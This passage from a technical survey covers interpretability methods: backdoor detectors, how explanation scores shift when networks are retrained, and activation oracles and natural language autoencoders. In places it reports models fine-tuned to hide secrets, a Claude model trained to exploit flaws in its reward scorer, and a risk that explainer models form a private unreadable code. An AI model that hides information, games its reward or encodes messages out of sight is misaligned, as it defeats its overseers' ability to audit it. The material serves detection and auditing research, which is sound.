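Another approach uses a network's outputs instead of its weights. The detector in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) runs a network on ten chosen inputs and uses the outputs to classify it as clean or backdoored. Its average AUC was 97%, meaning it scored a random backdoored network higher than a random clean one about 97% of the time. It also performed well on kinds of attack that weren't in its training set. Reordering or rescaling units can't affect this detector, because neither changes the outputs.

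A semantic backdoor responds to a natural but unusual kind of input instead of a distinct trigger pattern. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) describes these backdoors as significantly harder to detect. They are closer to the bank's problem, because a retrained credit network that treats an unusual group of clients differently has no artificial pattern for a detector to find.

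### What differs after the symmetry is gone

Retrained networks still differ after symmetry is fully accounted for. Reordering and rescaling never change a prediction, so two networks that predict differently compute different functions. Schürholt and colleagues measured how often pairs of networks that differed only in their seeds predicted the same class. The last column below is derived from their figures. Where two networks disagree, one explanation can match at most one of them, so if they agree on a share κ of inputs, the explanation's average fidelity to the two is at most (1 + κ)/2.

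| Networks differing only in seed | Average accuracy (%) | Average agreement (%) | Highest possible average fidelity of one shared explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 92.1 | 93.4 | 96.7 |
| Small network on MNIST | 91.1 | 88.5 | 94.3 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 | 74.2 | 77.6 | 88.8 |
| Small network on CIFAR-10 | 48.7 | 65.7 | 82.9 |
| Small network on STL-10 | 39.0 | 48.4 | 74.2 |

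For the ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, an explainer that gave the same explanation after every retraining would lose little fidelity. Each network is wrong on 7.9% of images and two networks disagree on 6.6%, so on average at least 58% of each network's mistakes are on images that the other also gets wrong. For the small STL-10 networks, explanations should change after retraining, because an explanation that stayed the same would be wrong about at least one network in the pair on more than half the images.

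Networks can also compute the same function in ways that no symmetry connects. Compare

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 0·ReLU(5x) and 0.3·ReLU(x) + 0.7·ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Both networks compute the absolute value of x. The first has a unit that does nothing, and the second splits one unit's work between two. Reordering and rescaling units cannot turn one network into the other, so an equivariant explainer could still describe them differently. Large networks usually have more units than they need, so they can compute the same function in many ways that differ like this.

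Retrained networks in the zoos do seem to differ internally. Schürholt and colleagues compared the activations of networks trained with different seeds, using a similarity score that ignores the order of the units and equals 100% for networks with equivalent activations. The averages for the small and medium-sized networks ranged from 68% to 92%. Some of the shortfall from 100% reflects differences in the networks' predictions, and some may reflect different ways of computing the same prediction. A formula or tree should not depend on how the network computes its predictions. Building in the symmetries isn't enough to ensure this, so an I-Net has to learn it from examples, such as networks trained with many seeds on the same task.

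## Explainers that score inputs, and what retraining does to the scores

Explainers that use only a network's inputs and outputs avoid the trouble I-Nets have with reordered units, but their scores still change a lot when researchers retrain the network. This is partly because two networks can have almost identical outputs and very different scores. Researchers have mostly tested how retraining affects scores calculated by fixed rules, so their results leave out the noise that a trained explainer would add.

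### Learning which pixels to keep

In *What You See is What You Classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues train an explainer network to produce masks for an image classifier whose weights stay fixed. A mask gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying the image by the mask keeps the pixels marked 1 and blanks out those marked 0. The explainer produces a mask for every class in one pass.

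During training, the program merges the masks for the classes that appear in image x into a single mask m. It then runs the classifier on the kept pixels, x·m, and on the removed pixels, x·(1 − m). The loss has four parts:

loss = classification + λ₁ · entropy + λ₂ · area + λ₃ · smoothness

The classification term is low when the classifier predicts the right classes from the kept pixels. The entropy term is low when the removed pixels contain no information about the classes that the classifier can use, so that its probabilities are nearly uniform. A mask that kept the whole image would make both terms low, so the area term penalises large masks. The smoothness term penalises differences between neighbouring pixels of the mask.

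The masks can expose a classifier's shortcuts. For one picture of a train, the mask included the tracks, and the other attribution methods also marked them as important. Most training pictures of trains also show tracks, so the classifier had probably learned to rely on them.

But the classification term uses the correct labels instead of the classifier's outputs. If the classifier mistakes a dog for a cat, the loss is still lower for a mask that helps it recognise the dog. The 2020 I-Net's loss had the same weakness. Using the classifier's outputs as the labels would remove this weakness.

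### Learning Shapley values

A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the output when the features are revealed one at a time in random order. The values of all the features add up to the difference between the output with every feature known and the output with none known. For d features,

φᵢ = (1/d) Σ_S [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|),

where S runs over all sets of the other features, v(S) is the output when only the features in S are known, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size.

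FastSHAP avoids this sum. Jethani and colleagues train a network with parameters θ to output all the scores for an input x and a class y, using the loss

L(θ) = average of ( v(S) − v(∅) − Σ_{i in S} φᵢ(x, y; θ) )²

over random inputs, classes and sets of features. In each step, the program picks a random set of features and checks whether their scores add up to the change in output that they cause together. It draws a set of k features with probability proportional to (d − 1) / (C(d, k) · k · (d − k)), which favours very small and very large sets. With these probabilities, and with scores that add up to the right total, the exact Shapley values minimise the loss. The training data therefore don't need to include any Shapley values.

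A correction makes the explainer's scores add up to the right total. Suppose the output is 0.20 with no features and 0.70 with all three, so the scores should add up to 0.50. If the explainer predicts 0.30, 0.10 and 0.04, the total is 0.06 too low. Splitting the difference equally adds 0.02 to each score, giving 0.32, 0.12 and 0.06.

Most networks can't run with features missing, so FastSHAP normally trains another network, called a surrogate, to predict the target's output from incomplete inputs. Learning from the target's outputs avoids the problem with correct labels, but the surrogate adds a source of noise because its training may turn out differently each time.

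On three tabular datasets, KernelSHAP, a standard sampling method, needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations to match the accuracy that FastSHAP reached in one pass. KernelSHAP took 454 minutes to explain 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and FastSHAP took 0.04 minutes. Training FastSHAP took 694 minutes, so it saves time after about 1,500 images. A bank that retrains its network would have to train FastSHAP again.

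If the explainer isn't retrained when the network changes, its scores will be misleadingly stable. FastSHAP and the mask explainer read only the input when they produce an explanation, so an explainer trained on the old network will give the same scores however the new one behaves. A crossed design therefore needs a new explainer for every pairing of target seed and explainer seed. With three of each, the CIFAR-10 setup would take about 104 hours of explainer training.

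### Translating features into object parts

Zhang, Yang and Wu (2019), in *Unsupervised Learning of Neural Networks to Explain Neural Networks*, train an explainer that reads an image classifier's activations. Its encoder has two tracks. One contains filters that should each respond to a single part of an object, such as a bird's head, and the other carries textures and noise. The encoder combines them as

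p · (part features) + (1 − p) · (other features),

and a decoder uses the result to rebuild the activations in the classifier's later layers. The loss adds the rebuilding error, a term −η log p that pushes p towards 1, and a penalty on filters that respond to more than one part. Nobody has to label the parts in the training images.

For a VGG-16 classifier trained on bird photographs, p was 0.96, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as 96% of the feature information representing object parts. For AlexNet, an older classifier, p was 0.58. The loss directly encourages a high p, so these values depend partly on η. Better evidence comes from how much the location of a filter's response shifts relative to the object. Lower scores on this measure are better, and the VGG-16 explainer's filters scored 0.049, compared with 0.137 for the classifier's own filters.

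The loss doesn't assign specific parts to specific filters, so after retraining with another seed, filter 12 might respond to heads instead of torsos. Comparing explanations filter by filter would then exaggerate the change. Comparing the total contribution of each part would be better. In one example, the torso contributed 45%, the neck 42% and the head 13%.

### Similar outputs, different slopes

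The simplest attribution is the gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to each feature. Compare

f(x) = x and g(x) = x + 0.01 · sin(500x).

A sine is always between −1 and 1, so the outputs never differ by more than 0.01. But the slopes are

f′(x) = 1 and g′(x) = 1 + 5 · cos(500x),

and the slope of g varies between −4 and 6. It is 6 at x = 0 and −4 at x = 0.0063. If x were income, two clients with almost the same income would get opposite explanations from g and the same explanation from f. More generally, adding ε · sin(kx) changes the output by at most ε and the slope by up to εk. Since k can be as large as we like, similar outputs don't guarantee similar gradients.

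Scores based on removing features are more stable than gradients. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) proves that if two models differ by at most ε on every possible input, their outputs with any set of features removed also differ by at most ε. A Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between two such outputs, so it can change by at most 2ε. Between f and g, a Shapley value can change by at most 0.02, while the gradient can change by 5.

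Averaging gradients along a line can still give scores that change a lot when the model changes slightly. Integrated gradients averages the model's slope for each feature along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the feature's change between the two inputs. Suppose a model has two features, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). Adding 0.01 · sin(500(x₁ − x₂)) to the model doesn't change its output anywhere on this line, because x₁ − x₂ is zero there. But it adds 5 to the slope for x₁ and −5 to the slope for x₂ at every point on the line, so the two scores change by 5 and −5.

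Trained networks seem to have steep local slopes of this kind, though less extreme. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) added slight noise to CIFAR-10 images. The noise reduced a classifier's accuracy only mildly, but it made the explanations of the classifier's outputs much less similar to the originals.

### Two features that always agree

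Suppose a bank records income twice, in columns x₁ and x₂ that are equal for every client. A network could use either column or any mixture of them. Its predictions for clients would be the same in every case, so we can't tell from them which column it uses. That may depend on the random seed used in training.

The table shows the scores for a client with x₁ = x₂ = 1 when the average output is 0. Baseline removal replaces a hidden feature with 0. Conditional removal averages over the hidden feature's values in the data where the known features have the same values as the client's.

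| Function | Gradient | Shapley values, baseline removal | Shapley values, conditional removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| x₂ | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 100x₁ − 99x₂ | 100, −99 | 100, −99 | 0.5, 0.5 |

With baseline removal, the program runs the function on inputs such as (1, 0), which no client has. The functions disagree on those inputs, although they agree on the data. With conditional removal, whichever column comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, because knowing its value also gives the other column's value. The second column then adds nothing. Each column comes first half the time, so each gets 0.5.

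Lin and colleagues prove in general that, with conditional removal, models that agree on all realistic inputs get the same scores. But a column the network ignores can get half the credit. That may be acceptable if the bank wants to know which information a prediction depends on, but it is misleading if the bank wants to know how an error in one column would affect the prediction.

FastSHAP's surrogate approximates conditional removal, so its scores should depend less on which column the network uses. Confirming this would require retraining the target, the surrogate and the explainer.

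### Experiments with text classifiers

Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained each of their text classifiers with 10 seeds, then repeated some experiments with 100. They explained the classifiers using attention weights, gradients, and LIME, which fits a small linear model to a classifier's outputs on altered copies of each text. None of these explainers was a separately trained network. On average, 40% to 60% of the words scored as most important differed between seeds.

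The 40% to 60% figure may make the change sound larger than it was. Madhyastha and Jain compared the top 20% of words using the Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of distinct words across both lists that appear in only one of them. Two ten-word lists that share seven words contain 13 distinct words, six of which appear in only one list, so their distance is 46%. If the 40% to 60% refers to this distance, the lists still shared 57% to 75% of their words. The comparison also included every test text, so some of the differences may come from texts on which the copies' predictions differed.

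Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2023) controlled for this in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*. They fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French language model, 200 times to distinguish news articles from opinion pieces, using different random seeds. The seed determined the starting weights of the last layers, the order of the texts and which units were switched off during training. They selected 100 copies with accuracies between 95.0% and 95.7%, and compared explanations only where the copies predicted the same class. To explain the predictions, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, a fixed rule that passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the words.

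The average correlation between two copies' explanations was 0.13 for one text and 0.38 for another. For the 100 most accurate copies, it was 0.15 and 0.42. For another article, the explanations for two copies emphasised punctuation and conjunctions, while the explanation for a third emphasised political actors such as "parties" and "government". The correlations come from only two short texts, so they show that large changes can happen but not how common such changes are.

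All 200 copies started from the same pre-trained model. A shared starting point made training more stable in the twin-network experiments and usually keeps the units in the same order, but the explanations for these texts were still unstable.

### Identical architectures and distinct explanations

*Agree to Disagree* (Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed) measures how easily a simple classifier can tell which of two retrained copies of a network an explanation came from. If the classifier is right a fraction M of the time, the separability is 2|M − 0.5|. Consistency is 1 minus the average separability, so it is 100% when the classifier can only guess and 0% when it is always right.

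They changed the seed, the order of the training data or the dropout rate, which is the share of units switched off at random in training. The explainers were SHAP and integrated gradients, both fixed procedures. The table shows the SHAP results.

| Target | Data | Accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Handwritten digits | 94.1 | 94 |
| Convolutional network | Handwritten digits | 99.0 | 7 |
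| ResNet-18 | Handwritten digits | 99.4 | 0 |
| Ensemble of ten ResNets | Handwritten digits | 99.1 | 22 |
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | 75.7 | 33 |
| Ensemble of three DenseNets | Chest X-rays | 80.8 | 34 |

Explanations can have a consistency of 0% and still be nearly identical. If one copy's explanations always scored a certain pixel 0.001 higher than the other's, a classifier could learn to tell them apart perfectly, even if every ranking was the same. The measure shows that retraining changes the explanations in a recognisable way, but it would take rank correlation or top-k overlap to show whether a doctor would notice. For the X-rays, Watson and colleagues also plotted the differences and found some in the lungs and heart, where they could affect a diagnosis.

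The support vector machine is stable because its training problem has a single best solution, so every run produces nearly the same model. Logistic regression has the same property. Bogaert and colleagues used it with 19 hand-designed text features and got the same explanation every time. Both models were less accurate than the networks, with 94% against about 99% on digits and 89% against about 95% on news articles.

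### Which part of the randomness matters

*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* reports that the model's seed matters far more than the explainer's seed, but this applies mainly to one of its three explainers, the contrastive explanation method. This method searches for a small change to the input that would alter the prediction. On one online course, copies of the model trained with different seeds all predicted which students would pass with a balanced accuracy of about 98%. But the method gave the time spent watching videos in week 10 an importance of 0.00 in one copy and 0.34 in another. Rerunning the search with a new seed made little difference. For LIME and SHAP, the explainer's seed also caused a lot of variation. None of the three explainers was a trained network.

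The model seed controls the starting weights, the order of the data and the pattern of dropout. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained groups of 100 networks, varying only one of these in each group. They scored inputs with four fixed-rule methods and compared only accurate copies that predicted the same class. On the tabular datasets, changing the starting weights generally produced the lowest top-k overlap. On images, the three sources of variation differed less.

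Reusing one set of starting weights could therefore help with attributions as well as with I-Nets, but it doesn't make the explanations less arbitrary. If one seed leads a network to use the first income column and another leads it to use the second, always using the first seed only hides the fact that the network could have used the second column.

Changing the type of model can also change the explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that tree-based and linear models can classify a person identically even though the explanations for their classifications differ. A bank that replaces a network with another type of model may therefore get different explanations even if every decision stays the same.

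### Changing the scores on purpose

The freedom that lets seeds change the scores also lets people produce misleading scores on purpose. In the example with two income columns, adding c(x₁ − x₂) to a network changes no client's prediction, but it adds c to one gradient and −c to the other. Someone could choose c to make either column look important.

Dombrowski and colleagues describe earlier work that altered the weights of real networks to produce almost any chosen explanation while keeping the outputs approximately unchanged. A lender could use this to hide discrimination. Other researchers modified models so that LIME and SHAP wouldn't detect the models' reliance on sensitive features. Lin and colleagues note that conditional removal can reveal such features, because it doesn't use the unrealistic inputs on which the modified model behaves differently.

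### Averaging

Averaging the scores from several copies reduces the effect of any one seed. If the explanations of any two copies have a correlation of ρ and similar variance, the correlation between the averages of two separate groups of k copies is

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The table applies this formula to correlations close to those that Bogaert and colleagues found for the 100 most accurate copies.

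| Copies in each average | Starting from ρ = 0.15 | Starting from ρ = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Three copies may therefore be too few. This fits the results of Watson and colleagues, whose ensemble of three networks was hardly more consistent than a single network on X-rays, while an ensemble of ten was clearly more consistent on digits.

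Averaging the scores also changes which model they explain. For gradients, and for Shapley values with a fixed way of removing features, the average of several networks' scores equals the scores for their average output. The averaged scores therefore describe the bank's system exactly if it makes decisions using the average output of ten networks. If it uses only one of the ten, the averaged scores describe what such networks tend to do and may be wrong about the one that rejected the client. For example, if half the networks use only income and half use only debt, the average gives equal credit to both, although no single network uses both. Reporting the spread of the scores as well as the average would reveal this.

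Madhyastha and Jain average weights within a single training run instead. Their method updates a running average of the weights after every batch of examples and replaces the network's weights with it at the end of each pass through the data. A variant updates the average only when the weights have moved more than usual. For convolutional networks, both versions reduced the divergence between the attention weights from different seeds by about 60% in one experiment. They also reduced the standard deviation of accuracy by 72% on average. Accuracy usually stayed the same or rose, although on a diabetes dataset it fell from 87.4% to 85.9%. The method trains only one network, so the explanation still describes the model that makes the decisions.

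### Smoother networks

Limiting how quickly a network's slope can change rules out ripples like 0.01 · sin(500x). Suppose two functions of x differ by at most ε, and the slope of each changes by at most H per unit of x. If their slopes differ by s at some point, the gap between the slopes can shrink by at most 2H per unit of distance in either direction. It therefore takes a distance of at least s/(2H) on each side to close. Over that stretch, the difference between the functions must change by at least s²/(2H). But it always lies between −ε and ε, so it can change by at most 2ε. Therefore

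s ≤ 2√(εH).

With ε = 0.01 and H = 1, the slopes can differ by at most 0.2. The ripple could change a slope by 5 because its own slope changes by up to 2,500 per unit.

Dombrowski and colleagues make networks smoother in three ways. Weight decay keeps the weights small. Softplus replaces the sharp corner of a ReLU unit with the curve (1/β) ln(1 + exp(βx)), whose slope changes by at most β/4 per unit of x. A penalty on curvature is added to the training loss. They tested these methods by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images and measuring the correlation between the explanations before and after. All three methods raised the correlation, and combining them worked best. They did not test retraining, so the bound above only gives a reason to expect some benefit there. Smoothness does not determine which of two identical columns a network uses, since x₁ and x₂ are both smooth functions.

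Adversarial training, which adds slightly altered inputs designed to mislead the network, had mixed results. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, it reduced the share of features that the contrastive method marked as important in one course from 18% to 5%. The scores also varied less between seeds in some courses, though this may be partly because scores that are always zero can't vary. LIME and SHAP did not improve, and their scores became more variable in a linear algebra course.

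### Coarser scores

Another remedy is to score groups of related features. In the example with two income columns, the columns' combined score is 1 for all four functions under every method. The bank can no longer say which column matters, but it could not have learned that from its predictions anyway.

Something similar seems to work for images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides each image into a grid and ranks the regions by their scores from Grad-CAM, a fixed rule based on gradients. It measures how strongly the rankings from differently trained models correlate. These correlations stayed highly stable when the models were retrained with new seeds, even though individual attribution maps can vary.

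*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes fixing the units of explanation before training. Every training run uses the same library of concepts, the same baseline and the same rule for adding up the concepts' contributions. This makes scores from different runs directly comparable, but retraining can still change a concept's score.

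## Training a language model to describe activations

Importance scores show which parts of an input affected a network's output, but not what information the network computed from them. A language model can describe that information in sentences if it can read the activations of the network being explained (the target). The target is usually a language model too. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a list of activations for every token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers.

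In 2023, OpenAI researchers gave GPT-4 passages of text along with one GPT-2 neuron's activation on each token, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, which instead inserts activations directly into a language model's prompt and trains the model to answer questions about them. Activation oracles extend LatentQA to more kinds of training data. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are trained to describe an activation in text from which it can be reconstructed, rather than to answer questions about it.

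### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the target. Karvonen and colleagues train one as follows:

1. Run the target on a text and save its activations at one layer, for one or more tokens.
2. Copy the target and attach a LoRA adapter, which is the only part that training will change.
3. Write a prompt for the copy that contains the layer number, one placeholder for each saved activation, and a question.
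4. Insert the saved activations at the placeholders, just after the copy's second layer.
5. Adjust the adapter so that the correct answer becomes more likely.

For three activations from layer 18, the prompt might be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where the first three question marks are placeholders for the activations. The oracle never receives the original text.

Here "an activation" means the whole list of numbers for one token, treated as a vector. If v is the saved activation and h is the copy's own activation at the placeholder, the inserted version is

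h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The formula rescales v to the length of h before adding it. For example, if h = (3, 4), its length is 5. A saved activation of (0, 20) becomes (0, 5), and the sum is (3, 9). A saved activation of (0, 0.2) would give the same sum, so the oracle receives the direction of the activation but not its size. This lets one oracle handle activations from layers where the typical size differs. Replacing h outright, as LatentQA does, made the copy's activations at the placeholders grow up to 100,000-fold during training.

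The training set has about one million examples:

| Task | Examples | What the oracle must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting nearby text | 600,000 | The tokens just before or after the saved activations |
| Classification | 336,000 | Yes or no, for example to "Is this statement true?" |
| Questions about instructions | 64,000 | A fact about the target's instructions, such as the tone it had to adopt |

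Predicting nearby text needs no labels, so any collection of documents can supply examples. It also seems to teach something the other two tasks don't, since with the total fixed at 400,000 examples, a mixture that included it did better on most measures than one made only of the other two. Training took about 10 hours on one H100 (a data-centre GPU) for a target model with 8 billion parameters, and about 90 GPU-hours on the newer H200 for one with 70 billion.

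In the main tests, Karvonen and colleagues or earlier researchers had fine-tuned the targets to hide something, but the oracles had trained only on activations from the original models. When the target hinted at a secret word, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. When the target followed a secret instruction written in code, the oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best such method. Another target assumed its user was a particular gender, and the oracle identified that gender 97% of the time. Methods that only prompt the target also did well, and the oracle matched or beat the best of them on two of these three tasks.

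An oracle doesn't need to be adjusted for each new question, which makes it easier to use than the earlier methods. However, *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that the oracle's answers come with no indication of confidence.

### Natural language autoencoders

Researchers can train an oracle only on questions they can already answer. NLA training avoids this limit by testing whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation.

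Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build an NLA from two copies of the target. The verbalizer receives an activation h in a fixed prompt and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and outputs an estimate ĥ of the activation. It keeps the target's layers up to the one that produced h, followed by a learned linear map with a constant. Training minimises

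L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²,

after scaling every activation to length 1. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.50 from h̄ and 0.15 from their reconstructions, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. Always guessing the average activation would score 0.

Training the reconstructor is ordinary supervised learning, with descriptions as inputs and activations as the correct outputs. The verbalizer is harder to train because choosing a word is a discrete step, so the error can't pass back through the text as a gradient. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning. In their open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and descriptions with smaller reconstruction errors get higher rewards. If three descriptions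 have errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, training makes the first more likely and the third less likely.

The reward doesn't require readable English, so the two models could develop a private code. In some early runs, the text did become garbled while the FVE rose. An untrained verbalizer also writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation from a later layer in place of a word. Training therefore begins with a supervised stage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a model would be using there to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to write these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the descriptions.

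The supervised stage usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from the style it learned at the start. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that this penalty is meant to prevent descriptions that help the reconstructor but that people can't understand. In the supervised stage, Claude's guesses about what matters in a text may bias the descriptions.

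Training an NLA also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or about 576 GPU-hours, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Karvonen and colleagues used about a sixth as many GPU-hours to train their oracle for a model more than twice the size, although they used different GPUs.

### Are the descriptions useful?

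A higher FVE doesn't guarantee a more informative description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks where they could predict what the activations should contain. Scores generally rose during reinforcement learning, but some gains were small. On classification, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%, so it had most of its ability on this task after the supervised stage. The same NLA had the lowest FVE of the three but the best results on four of the five tasks. FVE is therefore more useful for tracking one NLA through training than for comparing NLAs for different targets.

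The clearest practical result came from an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, even before the message contained any plausible clue. Researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and later found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. With an oracle, they would have had to think of asking about Russian.

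In a more systematic test, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Agents with an NLA could identify this cause without access to the training data, which agents with earlier tools couldn't reliably do. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found. An NLA also helped agents that could search all the training data, which mostly searched the later stages of training. It did not help agents that could search only the pre-training documents, where the flaws were described outright. An NLA is therefore most useful when the data behind a behaviour are missing or when nobody knows where to look for them.

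### One activation, two kinds of answer

Suppose a bank's chat assistant reads "I lost my job in March and wanted to ask about my loan". The bank saves the assistant's activation at the word "loan", which begins (0.8, −1.9, 0.3, …). The numbers and answers in this example are invented.

| Explainer | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | Is the customer likely to have trouble repaying? | Yes. |
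| Activation oracle | What was the customer's job? | The customer was a teacher. |
| NLA | None | A polite customer-service message about a personal loan. Recent unemployment suggests a request to delay payments. The next words are probably a question about monthly instalments. |

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) writes an oracle's answer as a ~ AO(· | h, q) and a verbalizer's description as z ~ AV(· | h). The answer depends on both the activation h and the question q, while the description depends only on h. Both are sampled at random, so a second run may produce different words.

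Nothing in the message mentions an occupation, so the answer "teacher" is a confabulation, though one the question invited. An NLA can also invent details, and it may leave out the one fact the bank needs. An oracle's failure to mention a fact doesn't prove that the fact is missing from the activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words.

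The oracle makes it easier to compare two versions of a target because the bank can ask it the same question about both. An NLA is better for noticing a change that nobody expected, but its descriptions of the two versions may differ only because they mention different things.

### Choosing what to read and how to insert it

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) varied several parts of Karvonen and colleagues' recipe for Qwen3-8B, an open 36-layer model from Alibaba. They trained each version on 50 million tokens, usually with three seeds, and scored it on AObench, a set of eleven tests in which 0 represents chance.

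| Version | AObench score |
|---|---|
| Original recipe | 0.244 |
| Nearby-text task uses the target's own writing | 0.274 |
| New question-and-answer data | 0.310 |
| All changes together, including more layers and stronger insertion | 0.435 |

The best single layer was layer 22, about 62% of the way through the model, which scored 0.025 higher than layer 18. Reading five adjacent layers raised the score by about 0.05. Earlier results differ somewhat. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles did better on the secret-keeping tests with activations from halfway through the target than from three-quarters of the way, and much worse on classification with activations from the first tenth. The best layer may depend on the question. In the Haiku 3.5 investigation, explanations from an NLA for a layer just before the middle mentioned the flawed scoring system, while those from an NLA for a layer two-thirds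 of the way through mentioned only specific biases.

Reading more positions usually helps because the relevant information can be spread over many tokens. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why the target was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Its answers scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with fifty. With about twenty, it matched the target model answering the same question from the full text. It also invented details less often as it read more activations. An exception is the secret-word test, where Karvonen and colleagues' oracle did better with one well-chosen position than with the whole text.

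Bauer and colleagues also tried a stronger insertion by doubling the added vector, so that the sum in the earlier example would be (3, 14) instead of (3, 9). This barely changed the overall score but raised a score for avoiding false claims from 79% to 85%. They suspect that one token rarely determines a language model's whole answer, so a normal-sized insertion has too little influence.

NLAs instead replace the placeholder's starting vector with the activation, scaled to a large fixed size. When Bauer and colleagues tried this for oracles on Qwen3-8B, every run performed significantly worse, though they did not run a controlled comparison. Karvonen and colleagues used replacement for their Claude Haiku 3.5 oracle, so the best method may depend on the model.

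### Choosing the training text and questions

Karvonen and colleagues' nearby-text task uses web pages and chat logs that the target model did not write. Bauer and colleagues argue that predicting the rest of a web page may require little more than the preceding words, while predicting the target's own reasoning should depend more on what its activations represent. The gain from switching to the target's own reasoning was only 0.03, so this argument has modest support.

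Improving the training questions helped more. Many of LatentQA's questions are about details of a complicated prompt that may be impossible to recover from the activations. An oracle trained on such questions learns to guess or to give safe, vague answers. To get better questions, Bauer and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 examples of Qwen's written reasoning. Sonnet split each example in two and wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the first part's words but might be answerable from its activations. For instance, if the first part ended halfway through a maths solution, the question might be whether the next step changes the method.

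Bauer and colleagues describe the overall gains in capability as marginal and the gains in ease of use as substantial. The score on AObench rose from 0.244 to 0.435, but that benchmark tests both what an oracle can detect and whether its answers are specific and free of obvious errors. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205. Oracles trained on narrow tasks matched, but never clearly beat, simple linear classifiers that read the same activations. The new recipe is worth using for its clearer answers, but someone who needs only a yes or no to one fixed question may do as well with a linear classifier.

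### Choosing the model that explains

Oracles and NLAs usually start as copies of the target, but the copy can be trained on another task first. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned NLA verbalizers into oracles by training them on LatentQA's questions, and these did better than oracles made directly from the target. However, oracles made from copies that had first learned to reproduce the preceding text were often about as good and took less computation to train, so an NLA isn't yet the most practical starting point for an oracle.

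The explainer could also be a different model from the one it explains. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared several explainers for Llama-3.1-8B in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained the explainers on directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a small number of components, which often correspond to concepts such as city names. Each explainer received a direction and described the text that activates it. Another model then used the description to predict how active the direction would be at each token. The scores below are the correlations between the predicted and actual values, multiplied by 100. The explainers weren't trained on whole activations, so the last column tests whether the skill carries over to them.

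| Explainer | New directions | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (same as the target) | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random starting projection | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with no explanation training | 36.4 | 43.3 |

A copy of the target was a better explainer than a model almost nine times its size. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same architecture, did just as well, so the explainer apparently needs to be similar to the target rather than identical. This suggests that an explainer may still work after its target is fine-tuned, and *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs lose little FVE on lightly fine-tuned versions of their targets.

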